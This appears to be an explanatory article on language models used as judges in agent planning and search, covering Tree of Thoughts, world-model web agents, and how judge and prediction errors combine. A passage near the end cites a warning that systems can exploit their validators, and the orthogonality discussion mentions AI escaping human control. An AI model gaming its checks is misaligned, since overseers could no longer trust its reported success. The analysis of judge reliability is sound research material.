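# Language models as judges of predicted outcomes in agent search

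## How a language model can score the outcomes a planner predicts

A planning agent predicts what several possible actions would lead to and takes the one with the best result, so it needs a way to compare results. A chess program uses a formula that weighs material and position, and robotics engineers have often written reward code for each task. Since about 2023, researchers have also built agents that use a language model to score the results. The user writes the goal as an ordinary sentence, the agent predicts the outcome of each action, and the language model reads the goal and each predicted outcome together and returns a score. Many of these agents operate websites, phones and desktop software, so their actions are clicks and keystrokes and the outcomes are new pages or screens. Others solve puzzles or control robots.

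Using a language model to score predicted outcomes is appealing because almost anyone can describe a goal in a sentence, while few people can write a reward function. It is less clear whether the agent ends up pursuing the goal described or whatever the model scores highly, and the two differ wherever the model makes mistakes.

### The parts and the selection rule

The *goal text*, g, is the sentence or paragraph that states what the agent should achieve, such as "book the cheapest refundable room". A *policy*, usually a language model, takes the current state s (such as a web page) and proposes K *candidate actions*. The *world model* W takes the state and one candidate and produces a *predicted outcome* ô, which may be a description, an image or a video. The *judge* J, a language model or a model that also reads images, takes the predicted outcome and the goal text and returns a score.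 The *search procedure* is ordinary program code that runs these models and determines how many candidates to try, how far to look ahead and which action to carry out.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, calls the simplest version of this "propose–simulate–score". *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) counts the model calls in each step. One call proposes K actions, K calls predict their outcomes, and one more picks the best action, for a total of K + 2. The agent then executes that action and starts again from what it observes. With five candidates, the agent makes seven times as many calls as one that simply picks an action.

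Predicting outcomes is useful because an agent that explores by taking real actions cannot undo many of them. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that a site like Amazon has many irreversible actions, such as submitting an order, creating an account or changing a privacy setting. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) opens with an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket.

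In symbols, the planner chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_K\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(\hat{o}_i(a),\, g\big), \qquad \hat{o}_i(a) \sim W(s,a).$$

For each candidate action, the planner predicts the outcome n times, a language model scores each prediction against the goal text, and the planner takes the action with the highest average score. It averages the scores because a language model can give a different prediction or score each time it runs. WebDreamer, built by Gu and colleagues, averages over several simulations and scorings, giving 1 for a completed task, 0.5 for one that is on track and 0 for one that is off track. Chae and colleagues use a single prediction per action. They also give the judge the current page and the action, as do Tang, Zhou and colleagues in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026), so J(ô, g) is shorthand for a somewhat longer prompt.

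A *value prompt* asks the judge to rate one outcome on its own, as in the formula. A common variation is the *vote prompt*, which shows the judge several outcomes and asks it to pick the best. Another common variation is to predict more than one step ahead. The world model predicts a page, the policy proposes an action on that predicted page, the world model predicts the next page, and so on for H steps. This chain is called a *rollout*, and H is the *horizon*. The agent executes only the first action of the chosen rollout, then plans again.

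### Why such a planner can take almost any objective

The world model predicts what would happen if the agent took an action, and the judge scores how well that outcome fits the goal. So changing only the goal text, while keeping the same world model, policy and search code, would make the agent look for the most expensive room instead of the cheapest.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning.

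In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a constructive argument for the thesis. Suppose aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip. A capable person would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a given policy would yield, or which policy would yield a lot of them. Both are questions of fact. An agent that answers them and acts on the answers will make paperclips without payment, and without any view about whether paperclips are worth having. The same argument applies to any other function that scores outcomes, as long as the search for high-scoring outcomes is tractable. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, likewise argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical designs and as physically possible machines.

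A planner with a replaceable goal text is a small working example of this argument, so it gives the thesis only limited support. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a very capable agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The philosopher Vincent Müller and a co-author object that the thesis needs only "instrumental intelligence", while the claim that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control needs general intelligence, so the two cannot both be premises of one argument for existential risk. Even if this objection is right, a predictor combined with a search can still serve many objectives.

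Real systems also separate prediction from preference less cleanly than the formula does. The world model of Chae and colleagues takes the user's instruction as an input. In WebDreamer's longer rollouts, Gu and colleagues found that the imagined follow-up actions tended to be ones that looked useful for the task, even when the predicted page did not offer them.

Yudkowsky's argument requires U to be a function of something the planner computes. He gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose design only admits goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to have a goal about diamonds in the environment. The thesis still holds, because it requires only that some possible agent have the goal, not that every design can accept it. But anyone building a particular planner must define the objective in terms of what its world model outputs.

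If the world model outputs named quantities, the objective can be a formula. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) gives an example for a simulated software sprint, where the score is features shipped, minus bugs, minus half the accumulated debt, after twelve steps. If the world model outputs images, the engineer can supply a goal image, which shows the finished state, and the program can measure how far each predicted image is from it. Both methods work, but they are limited. Somebody has to write a new formula for each task, and every quantity in it must already be a variable in the world model. A goal image specifies irrelevant details, such as the lighting in a picture of a block on a plate, and can't show some relevant ones, such as whether a hotel room is refundable.

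With a judge that reads text, the user can change the goal without new code or new training, and the outcome can be any page or description that a language model can read. This doesn't establish that text can express every goal. The judge's score is also harder to inspect than a formula, because it depends on a prompt and billions of model weights. And a free-text outcome may be incomplete. Li and colleagues observe that natural language is easy for language models to write and read but does little to ensure that a predicted state is consistent and complete.

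### Heuristic or objective

A search can use a judge's score as a *heuristic* or as an *objective*. A heuristic steers the search towards promising options, while a separate test determines whether the agent has reached the goal. A score used as an objective is the only test of success.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes prompting a language model to serve as the search heuristic. Earlier search programs used heuristics that people had programmed, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or that a network had learned, as in the Go program AlphaGo. The researchers wrote that the model's ratings need not be perfect, only approximately helpful. That is fair for a puzzle like the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. The model rates half-finished attempts, but an answer counts only if it uses each number exactly once and the arithmetic comes to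 24. A bad rating can therefore make the search miss a solution, but it cannot make a wrong answer count as correct. A test like this, which does not depend on the judge, is a *ground-truth check*. The paper's creative-writing task has no correct answer to check against, so the researchers relied on scores from GPT-4 and on human comparisons.

*Mind-Studio* (2026), which plans in video games, separates planning from checking whether subgoals have been met. Its planner looks ahead through a predicted game, but the program credits a subgoal only when the required condition holds in the real game state.

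Benchmarks for web agents include scoring code that is separate from the judge, and the published success rates come from that code. But the agent can't access the code while it works, so the judge's score serves as its objective even in papers that report a ground-truth success rate. WebDreamer stops when its model issues a stop action, when it reaches the step limit, or when it has repeated an action more than three times, and none of these establishes that the task is done. Outside a benchmark there is often no scoring code at all, and the user may discover a problem with the refund terms only when asking for the money back.

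A search score guides the search on one problem and is then discarded. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights over many episodes. The survey finds that tree search is most effective where a reliable final check exists, such as a numeric checker or a set of unit tests. It also finds that a score only weakly related to correctness can mislead the search, especially when the search selects strongly for high scores.

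### Judge error and prediction error

Let U(x) be the true worth of an outcome x under the goal the user intended, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the judge's scores. The planner acts on J(ô, g), the score of the predicted outcome. The user receives U(o), the worth of the outcome o that really follows. The total error for one action is the difference between them, and adding and subtracting U(ô), the true worth of the predicted outcome, splits it in two:

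$$J(\hat{o}, g) - U(o) \;=\; \underbrace{\big[\,J(\hat{o}, g) - U(\hat{o})\,\big]}_{\text{judge error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big[\,U(\hat{o}) - U(o)\,\big]}_{\text{prediction error}}$$

This is an identity, so it holds however accurate the models are. Either term can be negative, so a harsh judge can mask an optimistic world model. If the total is at most ε in size for every candidate, the chosen action is worth at most 2ε less than the best candidate, because at worst the planner overrates its choice by ε and underrates the best one by ε.

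In a hypothetical example, an agent's goal text is "book the cheapest refundable room", and a hotel site lists three rooms. The current page shows the prices, but the cancellation terms appear only after a click.

- Room A costs €80 and is non-refundable, so booking it is worth 0.
- Room B costs €95 and is refundable. It is the right answer and worth 1.
- Room C costs €120 and is refundable. Call it 0.5, for a room that can at least be cancelled.

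The judge scores the three predicted outcomes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The planner books room A, which the traveller then has to keep. Room A is a *false positive*, an outcome that the judge accepts although it does not meet the goal. The total error is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the 0.9 came from an error in the prediction or in the judging. The world model may have predicted "a confirmation page for a double room at €80, breakfast included" and left out the refund terms. If everything unstated is assumed to be in order, that describes a refundable room at €80, which is exactly what the traveller wanted and would be worth 1. In that case the error is entirely in the prediction, and the judge's score was even slightly low. Or the prediction may have been accurate and included the words "no refunds after booking", but the judge overlooked them and rewarded the low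 price.

| What happened with room A | J(ô, g) | U(ô) | U(o) | Judge error | Prediction error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction left the refund terms out | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prediction included them, judge overlooked them | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Terms left out, silence read as even odds | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The bottom row is there because the charitable reading is a choice. Suppose half of all such rooms are refundable. Then a description that doesn't mention the refund terms is worth 0.5 on average, and part of the blame moves to the judge, which should have given a lower score to a description that omitted the one condition spelled out in the goal text. The choice of convention changes the split but not the total, so anyone who reports a split for text predictions should state how they treat omissions.

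The remedies also differ. A more accurate world model will not fix a judge that overlooks terms in the description, and a more careful judge cannot recover terms that the description omits, though it can avoid assuming them. Averaging helps when only some predictions omit the terms. If three predictions out of four omit them and score 0.9, and the fourth includes them and scores 0.1, room A averages 0.7 and the planner correctly books room B at 0.8. Averaging does not help if every prediction omits the terms, and some omission is deliberate. WebDreamer instructs its world model to describe only the action's effects, and to do so concisely. When Chae and colleagues sorted 50 faulty predictions from their own world model, 24% were true but too generic to be useful, and 42% contained things that would not be there, such as products the shop did not sell.

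When prediction error is defined by its effect on an outcome's worth, a missing refund clause counts as a large error and a wrong banner colour as none. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) supports this definition. Its experiment held a world model's total prediction error fixed and moved the error between details that affect the decision and details that do not. Planning success was closely associated with error on the details that affect the decision, but only weakly with total error.

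Researchers can isolate either term by removing the other. With a hand-written formula as the objective there is no judge to err, and *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* has a comparison of that sort. Looking three steps ahead through an accurate program scored 7.5, the same as looking ahead in the true environment. Looking two steps ahead through states that a language model predicted scored 0.0, below the 5.0 of a simple rule with no lookahead. (Some of the model's replies were unreadable to the program, so not all of that loss is false prediction.)

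The judge can be tested separately from the predictor by giving it the real outcome, so that ô = o and the prediction error is zero. Chae and colleagues did this with language models from 2024. GPT-4o chose the right action out of ten 53% of the time when given only the current page, and 73% of the time when also given the page each action led to. Prediction error can't explain the remaining 27% of failures, because those pages were real. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the judge real future screenshots at every step of a task. They traced most of the remaining failures to poor reasoning about those screenshots, often a failure to recognise whether the task was finished.

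## Tree of Thoughts and the value prompt

Asking a language model to score the steps of a search goes back to Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues introduced in May 2023. RAP, a method from about the same time, also searched over a language model's own reasoning. Tree of Thoughts searches over pieces of text, with no web pages or robots involved, and the same model writes and rates the text.

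A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and in ordinary generation it does not go back. *Chain-of-thought* prompting has the model write intermediate steps before the answer. This helps on many problems, but an early mistake still stays in the text. In the Game of 24, about 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts could no longer succeed after the first step, roughly the first three words (such as "4 + 9"). To address this, Yao and colleagues drew on Newell, Shaw and Simon, who from the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions, with rules of thumb for choosing which branch to follow.

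### Thoughts, ratings and search

A *thought* is a piece of text that serves as one step toward solving the problem. It may be a word or two in a crossword, a line of arithmetic in the Game of 24, or a short plan for a piece of writing. It has to be short enough for the model to produce several good alternatives and long enough for it to tell whether the thought helps. A *state* is the problem plus the thoughts written so far. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the algorithm controlling the search is external to the language model.

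The model generates thoughts in one of two ways. When thoughts can vary widely, as with writing plans, the program runs the same prompt several times and collects the answers. When the options are few and short, repeated runs would produce many duplicates, so the program uses a single *propose prompt* to request a list of possible next steps. In the Game of 24, each line of the list gives an operation and the numbers left over, such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)". The model therefore also predicts the result of each step, as a world model would. Because this prediction takes only simple arithmetic, Tree of Thoughts is fairly well suited to studying judge errors separately from prediction errors.

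The value prompt for this game asks whether the leftover numbers can reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) reproduces the released wording, which has "likely" in place of "maybe" and includes eight worked examples. For 10 and 14, the example adds them, gets 24 and answers "sure". For 10, 10 and 11, it tries two calculations and concludes that the numbers are all too big. So the rating rests partly on trying a few continuations and partly on common sense about size. The program asks three times per state and adds up the answers with fixed weights:

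$$V(s) = 20\,n_{\text{sure}} + 1\,n_{\text{likely}} + 0.001\,n_{\text{impossible}}$$

The weights are ad hoc and heavily favour "sure". A state with one "sure" and two "impossible" answers scores 20.002, while a state rated "likely" all three times scores 3. A single overconfident answer can therefore lift a dead end above states that could still lead to a solution.

Even the worked examples contain a misjudgement. The example for 5, 6 and 6 shows two calculations that don't reach 24 and a rating of "likely", although 5 × 6 − 6 = 24. The example for 5, 7 and 8, which can't make 24, has the same rating. The misjudgement may do little harm, because a state rated "likely" can still be among the best few. The project's README, mirrored on the software index Ecosyste.ms, has a sample solution for 4, 5, 6 and 10 that passes through 5, 6 and 6.

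For writing, Yao and colleagues used a vote prompt. The program runs it five times and keeps the candidate with the most votes.

Two standard algorithms use these judgements:

- *Breadth-first search* extends every state it holds by one thought, rates all the results and keeps the best b. The researchers used it for the Game of 24 with b = 5 and for writing with b = 1.
- *Depth-first search* follows the most promising thought, then the most promising continuation of that, until it has a full answer or the judge's rating falls to a threshold. In the latter case it *prunes* the state, meaning that it abandons everything below it. Either way, it then backs up and tries the next option. The researchers used this for crosswords, which can take ten steps.

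Breadth-first search compares states with one another, so underrating a state does no damage if the judge underrates the others equally. Depth-first search with a threshold compares each state with that threshold instead, so a single rating that is too low can cut off a whole branch.

### One game, step by step

The paper's worked example starts from 4, 9, 10 and 13.

1. The model proposes first steps. One is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. Another is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13.
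2. The model rates each set of leftovers. For 10, 13 and 13 it calculates (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, and answers "impossible". The answer is right, although two failed attempts don't prove it. If all three ratings agree, this state scores 0.003. The other state can reach 24, because (13 − 9) × 6 = 24, and it scores 60 if the model notices this every time.
3. From 6, 9 and 13, the model proposes 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9, and 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6. No operation on 7 and 9 makes 24. Multiplying 4 by 6 does.
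4. The model takes the last step, 4 × 6 = 24, and combines the three lines into one expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

In the released code, the model also rates the finished answers as "sure" or "impossible", so its judgement helps determine which answer the program returns. The experimenters check the arithmetic afterwards, when they count successes. According to the README, the output can be wrong. A user who ran the program without the arithmetic check would have to rely on the model's rating alone.

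### The 2023 results and where the gain came from

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a puzzle website that sorts them by how long people take to solve them. They tested on games 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 7.3% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 4.0% |
| GPT-4, most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate | 45% |
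| GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |
| GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 19% |

Some of this gain could come simply from generating more text. To check, the researchers generated 100 chains of thought per game and counted the game as solved if any of them was right, which gave 49%. The tree search did better with less text, using 5,500 tokens (word fragments) per game against about 6,700 for the 100 chains, but it cost more, at $0.74 a game against $0.47. A later rerun of the 74% experiment scored 69%, which the README attributes to randomness in GPT-4's output, so differences of a few points in these figures mean little.

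The researchers also swapped models to see whether generating or judging mattered more. With GPT-4 generating and the weaker GPT-3.5 judging, the search solved 64%, 10 points lower than with GPT-4 in both roles. With GPT-3.5 generating and GPT-4 judging, it solved 31%, a drop of 43 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, likewise found that the generator matters more, as models of different sizes were about equally good at judging but differed significantly at generating.

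A weak generator doesn't always limit the result. *Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) used a GPT-3.5 model to generate thoughts and GPT-4-Turbo to judge them, and solved 89.4% of games. Its search could return to earlier steps, request new thoughts and run for up to an hour on one game, so poor proposals slowed it more than they reduced the number of games solved. Because Liu changed the search algorithm and the judge together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The search's reward was also a language model's opinion that the answer was correct.

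Later methods have beaten all of these scores. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), a search method solved 81% of games with about 15,300 tokens, fewer than Tree of Thoughts used in the same comparison. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that works both forwards from the numbers and backwards from 24, and it solved all 95 games in its test set.

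### "Coherent" as a goal

The Game of 24 is a poor test of whether a goal can be set in ordinary words, because "reach 24" has an exact meaning and an ordinary program could try every combination. The creative-writing task is a better test. GPT-4 received four random sentences, and one set included advice on handstands and a statement that space smells of seared steak. The model had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of the sentences.

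Nobody has a formal definition of "coherent" that a program could apply. Yao and colleagues use the word in the instruction, and their vote prompt has GPT-4 pick the most promising choice for that instruction. Anything more specific about coherence has to come from GPT-4's training.

The program generated five plans, took five votes and kept the winner, then did the same with five passages based on that plan. To measure the results, the researchers used a separate GPT-4 prompt to score each passage from 1 to 10, and some of them compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one.

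| Measure | Tree of Thoughts | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Average GPT-4 score | 7.56 | 6.93 |
| Pairs in which people preferred it | 41 | 21 |

People found the remaining 38 pairs similarly coherent.

The GPT-4 score is weak evidence, because GPT-4 also chose the passages. If it favours some feature that readers don't care about, passages with that feature will be more likely to be chosen and will also score higher. The human comparison doesn't have this problem, and it isolates the judge's effect quite well. The chain-of-thought method also writes a plan and then a passage, but only one of each, so random votes would have given roughly the same quality as no search. If readers had no preference, a split as uneven as 41 to 21 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. GPT-4's votes therefore agreed at least a little with these readers' judgments of coherence. The readers were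 few and had worked on the paper, though, and they saw no difference in more than a third of the pairs.

A simpler method did just as well on the GPT-4 score. GPT-4 rewrote a passage until it judged the text "perfectly coherent", for up to five rounds. This raised the score of directly written passages from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above that of passages produced by search. Rewriting the search passages raised their score to 7.91. The human comparison didn't include the rewritten passages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement readers would notice.

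The evidence for expressibility is therefore modest. An undefined word worked as a selection criterion when the judge twice chose the best of five candidates. With such light selection, a judge's peculiar preferences have little opportunity to dominate.

### Crosswords and the word "agend"

Crosswords have an answer key, so the judge's mistakes can be identified. Yao and colleagues used 20 puzzles, each with a five-by-five grid and ten clues. After each word, the program worked out which letters were fixed for the remaining clues, and GPT-4 judged whether each clue still had a possible answer. If GPT-4 judged any clue impossible, the program pruned that state. This pruning is often justified. For example, no word meaning "to heap" fits the pattern "tm_s_", so a grid that requires one cannot be completed correctly.

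But small crosswords often use rare words. One solution contained "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 treated as a misspelling of "agenda". The judge could therefore reject a correct grid. The pruning rule made such errors more damaging, because a single wrong "impossible" for any open clue was enough to discard the grid. For illustration, if the judge wrongly rejected 5% of answerable clues, independently of each other, a correct grid with eight open clues would survive with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

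The researchers tested several versions of the search:

| Version | Words correct | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Same search, outputting the best state it visited | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |

The result in the third row requires the answer key, so the program could not have achieved it alone. The row also shows a fault in how the program chose its output, separate from the judge's fault. The search stopped after at most 100 steps and output the most filled-in grid, taking the first if several tied. In three games, it had reached the correct solution but output a different grid.

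Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution in four games, three of which the search with pruning did not solve. So the judge's rejections probably blocked some solutions. But removing them made the overall result worse, because the search used its limited steps on hopeless grids and output only one of the four solutions it reached. A judge that makes mistakes can still be much better than no judge. With only 20 puzzles, though, the differences in games solved are small, and the share of correct words is the steadier measure.

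These errors are false negatives, unlike the false positive in the hotel example. The judge rejected something good, so the search missed a solution. A dictionary would have helped with "agend", and the researchers suggested letting the model look things up.

### Rating a state and testing for the goal

The crossword program had no way to check whether a grid was correct. Older search programs have a separate component, the *goal test*, which returns true or false for a finished solution. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) restates the method in the terms of classical search and notes that some earlier descriptions did not clearly separate the goal test from the evaluation of unfinished states. Separating them shows a difference between the three tasks.

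| Task | How the model rates states | What tests the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | "Sure", "maybe" or "impossible" for each state | Arithmetic |
| Crosswords | "Impossible" for any clue prunes the state | The answer key, after the search |
| Creative writing | Votes among five candidates | The same model's votes |

In creative writing, the model's judgement is both the heuristic and the objective. Sharon observes that there is no other option when neither validity nor quality can be computed. This makes pruning unsound. Discarding a provably impossible state loses nothing, but here the search discards plans because they received fewer votes, and one of those plans might have led to the best passage.

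The restatement also shows which guarantees the method lacks. In classical search, a heuristic estimates the remaining distance to the goal. A heuristic that never overestimates this distance is *admissible*, and algorithms such as A* can use it to guarantee the shortest solution. A language model's rating is usually an impression of how likely a state is to succeed rather than an estimate of distance, and nothing ensures that it errs in only one direction. Sharon surveyed a dozen combinations of method and task and found none that calculated its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. Those that used exact computation used it to check finished answers.

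Votes also only rank the candidates shown together, so they don't produce scores that the program could compare across branches. And because a state is a sequence of text, the program can treat one position as two. In the game above, subtracting 4 from 10 and then 9 from 13 leaves 4 and 6, as does doing the subtractions in the other order, and both versions can take up places among the best five. Some of this is easy to fix in an arithmetic game, but Sharon lists reliable detection of equivalent states as an open problem for text in general.

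### What external search is for now

In 2023, Tree of Thoughts let GPT-4 backtrack from a bad step, which it rarely did unaided. Even then, the benefit was small on tasks the model already did well. Yao and colleagues' search raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82% to 83% on a set of general-knowledge puzzles.

Models trained to reason at length now do much of this search and evaluation in their own text. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined reasoning traces from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The o1 trace jumped back abruptly to earlier points, and R1 spent a significant part of its text evaluating its own work. In one example, Gemini made an incorrect check and returned to the beginning. Judge error therefore remains, but it is harder to isolate because a long reasoning trace mixes evaluation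 with everything else. Tree of Thoughts produces a separate rating for each state, which a person can read and a programmer can replace.

External search also needs many model calls and a program to coordinate them. *TSLM* (2026) criticises it for this and instead trains a model to generate a tree of alternatives itself. Where external search is still used, a trained verifier has often replaced the value prompt. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes the verifier as an essential component and the *process reward model*, which rates each reasoning step, as a widely used type. One such model was trained on 800,000 human-labelled steps.

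The survey by Wei and colleagues reports that tree search commonly improves results by 10–40% over a single direct answer in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. For open-ended text, the gains over a strong single attempt are usually small, much as in the creative-writing experiment. The survey also describes using search to find good solutions and then training a model on them, so that the model needs less search afterwards. Adding more search also has risks. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, warn that a system can exploit its validators, and that attempts to recover from an error often turn into repeated retries.

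External search is also still used for agents that act on something outside their own text, such as a website, where a step can be much harder to undo than a line of arithmetic.

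## Web agents that try pages and go back

Some web agents search by visiting real pages and going back when a page doesn't help. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) reported the first success with this approach on realistic websites. Their agent clicks, waits for the page to load, and then has a judge score how well the result fits the instruction. There is no prediction error because the judge scores real outcomes instead of predicted ones.

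The agent can go back because the websites are copies that a program can reset. The WebArena benchmark has 812 tasks on five such sites, including a shop, a forum and a map. VisualWebArena has 910 more on three sites, and its tasks also require the agent to understand images. In one, the agent must find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000. A script checks each task and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. People succeed on 78% of WebArena tasks and 89% of VisualWebArena tasks.

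### Best-first search

The program keeps a queue of pages to examine, called the *frontier*, and always takes the most promising one next.

1. The program goes to the page at the top of the queue, and the judge scores it from 0 to 1.
2. If the score reaches a set threshold, or the judge has scored 20 pages, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page found so far.
3. Otherwise, the policy suggests what to do next. The program samples 20 suggestions and keeps the five most common.
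4. The program tries each of these actions and adds the resulting pages to the queue, up to five actions deep. A new page starts with the score of the page it came from, because scoring it immediately would require more backtracking.

After reaching the best page, the agent starts a new search from there, until it has taken five actions in total.

The browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position, so the program returns to an earlier page by resetting the site and replaying every action that led there. This is slow, and it can't undo an order placed on a live website. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking irreversible actions, or predicting their effects with a world model, as WebDreamer does.

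### Twenty judgments per page

The judge, GPT-4o, receives the instruction, the latest screenshots, the list of actions so far and the page's address. It judges whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, whether it is on the right track. Success counts as 1, a failure on the right track as 0.5, and any other failure as 0. The program runs this evaluation 20 times, with random sampling so that the reasoning varies, and averages the scores.

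Averaging the judgments hides how much they differ. A page scores 0.5 if all 20 judgments are that the agent is on the right track, but also if ten are that it has succeeded and ten that it has failed outright.

The judge's prompt also specifies the goal in more detail than the user's request does. For example, a review the agent has typed but not posted counts as a failure, and a question counts as answered only if the agent gives the answer in its final "stop" action. The researchers wrote rules like these for three types of task, and the rules are reasonable interpretations of what a user wants.

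The agent uses the judge's score both to guide its search and to decide when to stop. Once a page's score reaches the threshold, the agent doesn't look for a better one. In one published example, no page reached 1.0, so the agent used its whole search budget and chose a page that scored 0.68, which was correct. A page scores 1.0 only if the judge rates it a success all 20 times. If those judgments are independent, a wrong page that the judge rates a success half the time would reach 1.0 less than once in a million tries, but one that it rates a success 95% of the time would reach 1.0 in 36% of tries.

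### Changing only the judge

On VisualWebArena, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%, a record in 2024. On WebArena, search raised the rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. Newer models have since scored higher without search. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, measured 45% for a plain Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on an updated VisualWebArena.

Koh and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is more informative about judges. They used the same GPT-4o agent on 200 VisualWebArena tasks and changed only what scored the pages.

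| Judge | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a smaller open model, 20 judgments | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, five judgments | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own script | 43.5% |

Search adds 19 points when the script is the judge, 4 with one GPT-4o judgment, and 12.5 with 20 of them, about two-thirds of the script's gain. Depending on the judge, the same search can be barely worth running or can raise success by half. Each point is only two tasks, however, so the difference between 28.5% and 30.0% means little. LLaVA was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only one image, so it saw the current page but not the earlier ones.

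The script is also an imperfect judge. It gives no credit for partial progress, so it can't guide the search towards a page that is closer to the goal. It also makes mistakes. Andrade and colleagues found that VisualWebArena's original scripts recognised only 58% of the runs that people labelled successful. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on 165 WebArena tasks, where human review added 5 to 8 percentage points to the success rates of agents built on GPT-5.5.

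These mistakes affect how to read the last two rows of the table. When the script is the judge, it also grades the result, so its mistakes can't lower the agent's score. When GPT-4o is the judge, it can choose a page that a person would accept but the script rejects. Some of the remaining 6.5 points may therefore come from errors in the script.

Even with the script as judge, the agent failed 56.5% of the tasks. In those cases the search never settled on a page the script would accept, and more accurate judgments of the pages it visited would not have helped.

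### Random error and shared bias

The error of a single judgment, J(o, g) − U(o), splits into a part b that is the same every time the judge sees this page, and a part that varies from one judgment to the next, with variance σ². The expected squared error of an average of n judgments is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{J}_n - U)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Twenty judgments remove 95% of the random part and none of b.

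Suppose a judge rates each page as a success or a failure, and it rates the right page a success 70% of the time and a wrong page 40% of the time. With one judgment per page, the right page scores higher only 42% of the time, mostly because the two often tie. With 20 judgments per page, averaged, it scores higher about 97% of the time. If the wrong page is misleading and the judge rates it a success 80% of the time, the wrong page scores higher 24% of the time with one judgment and about 70% of the time with 20. Averaging makes the scores more consistent, but it helps the agent choose the right page only if the judge rates that page higher on average.

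*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured random variation in the verdicts of two small OpenAI models. Each model compared the same pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. This was a hard test because the pairs were deliberately close in quality. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, and repeats beyond about 20 added little. One model also favoured whichever answer came first, which repeating the question in the same order would not correct.

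On web tasks, repeated judgments by the same model share many of their errors. Andrade and colleagues had models judge complete VisualWebArena runs and found that they accepted far too many failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of failed runs with one judgment and 48% with a majority vote of eight. In one run, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It put the first search result in the cart without comparing prices or checking out, and the judge accepted the run as a success.

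Using several different models as judges can reduce errors specific to one model. *CyclicJudge* (2026) derives a formula for benchmark scoring in which the bias term shrinks only as the number of different judges grows. But the formula measures each judge's bias relative to the panel's average, so an error that every judge makes remains in the score. Andrade and colleagues found excessive acceptance in every model family they tested.

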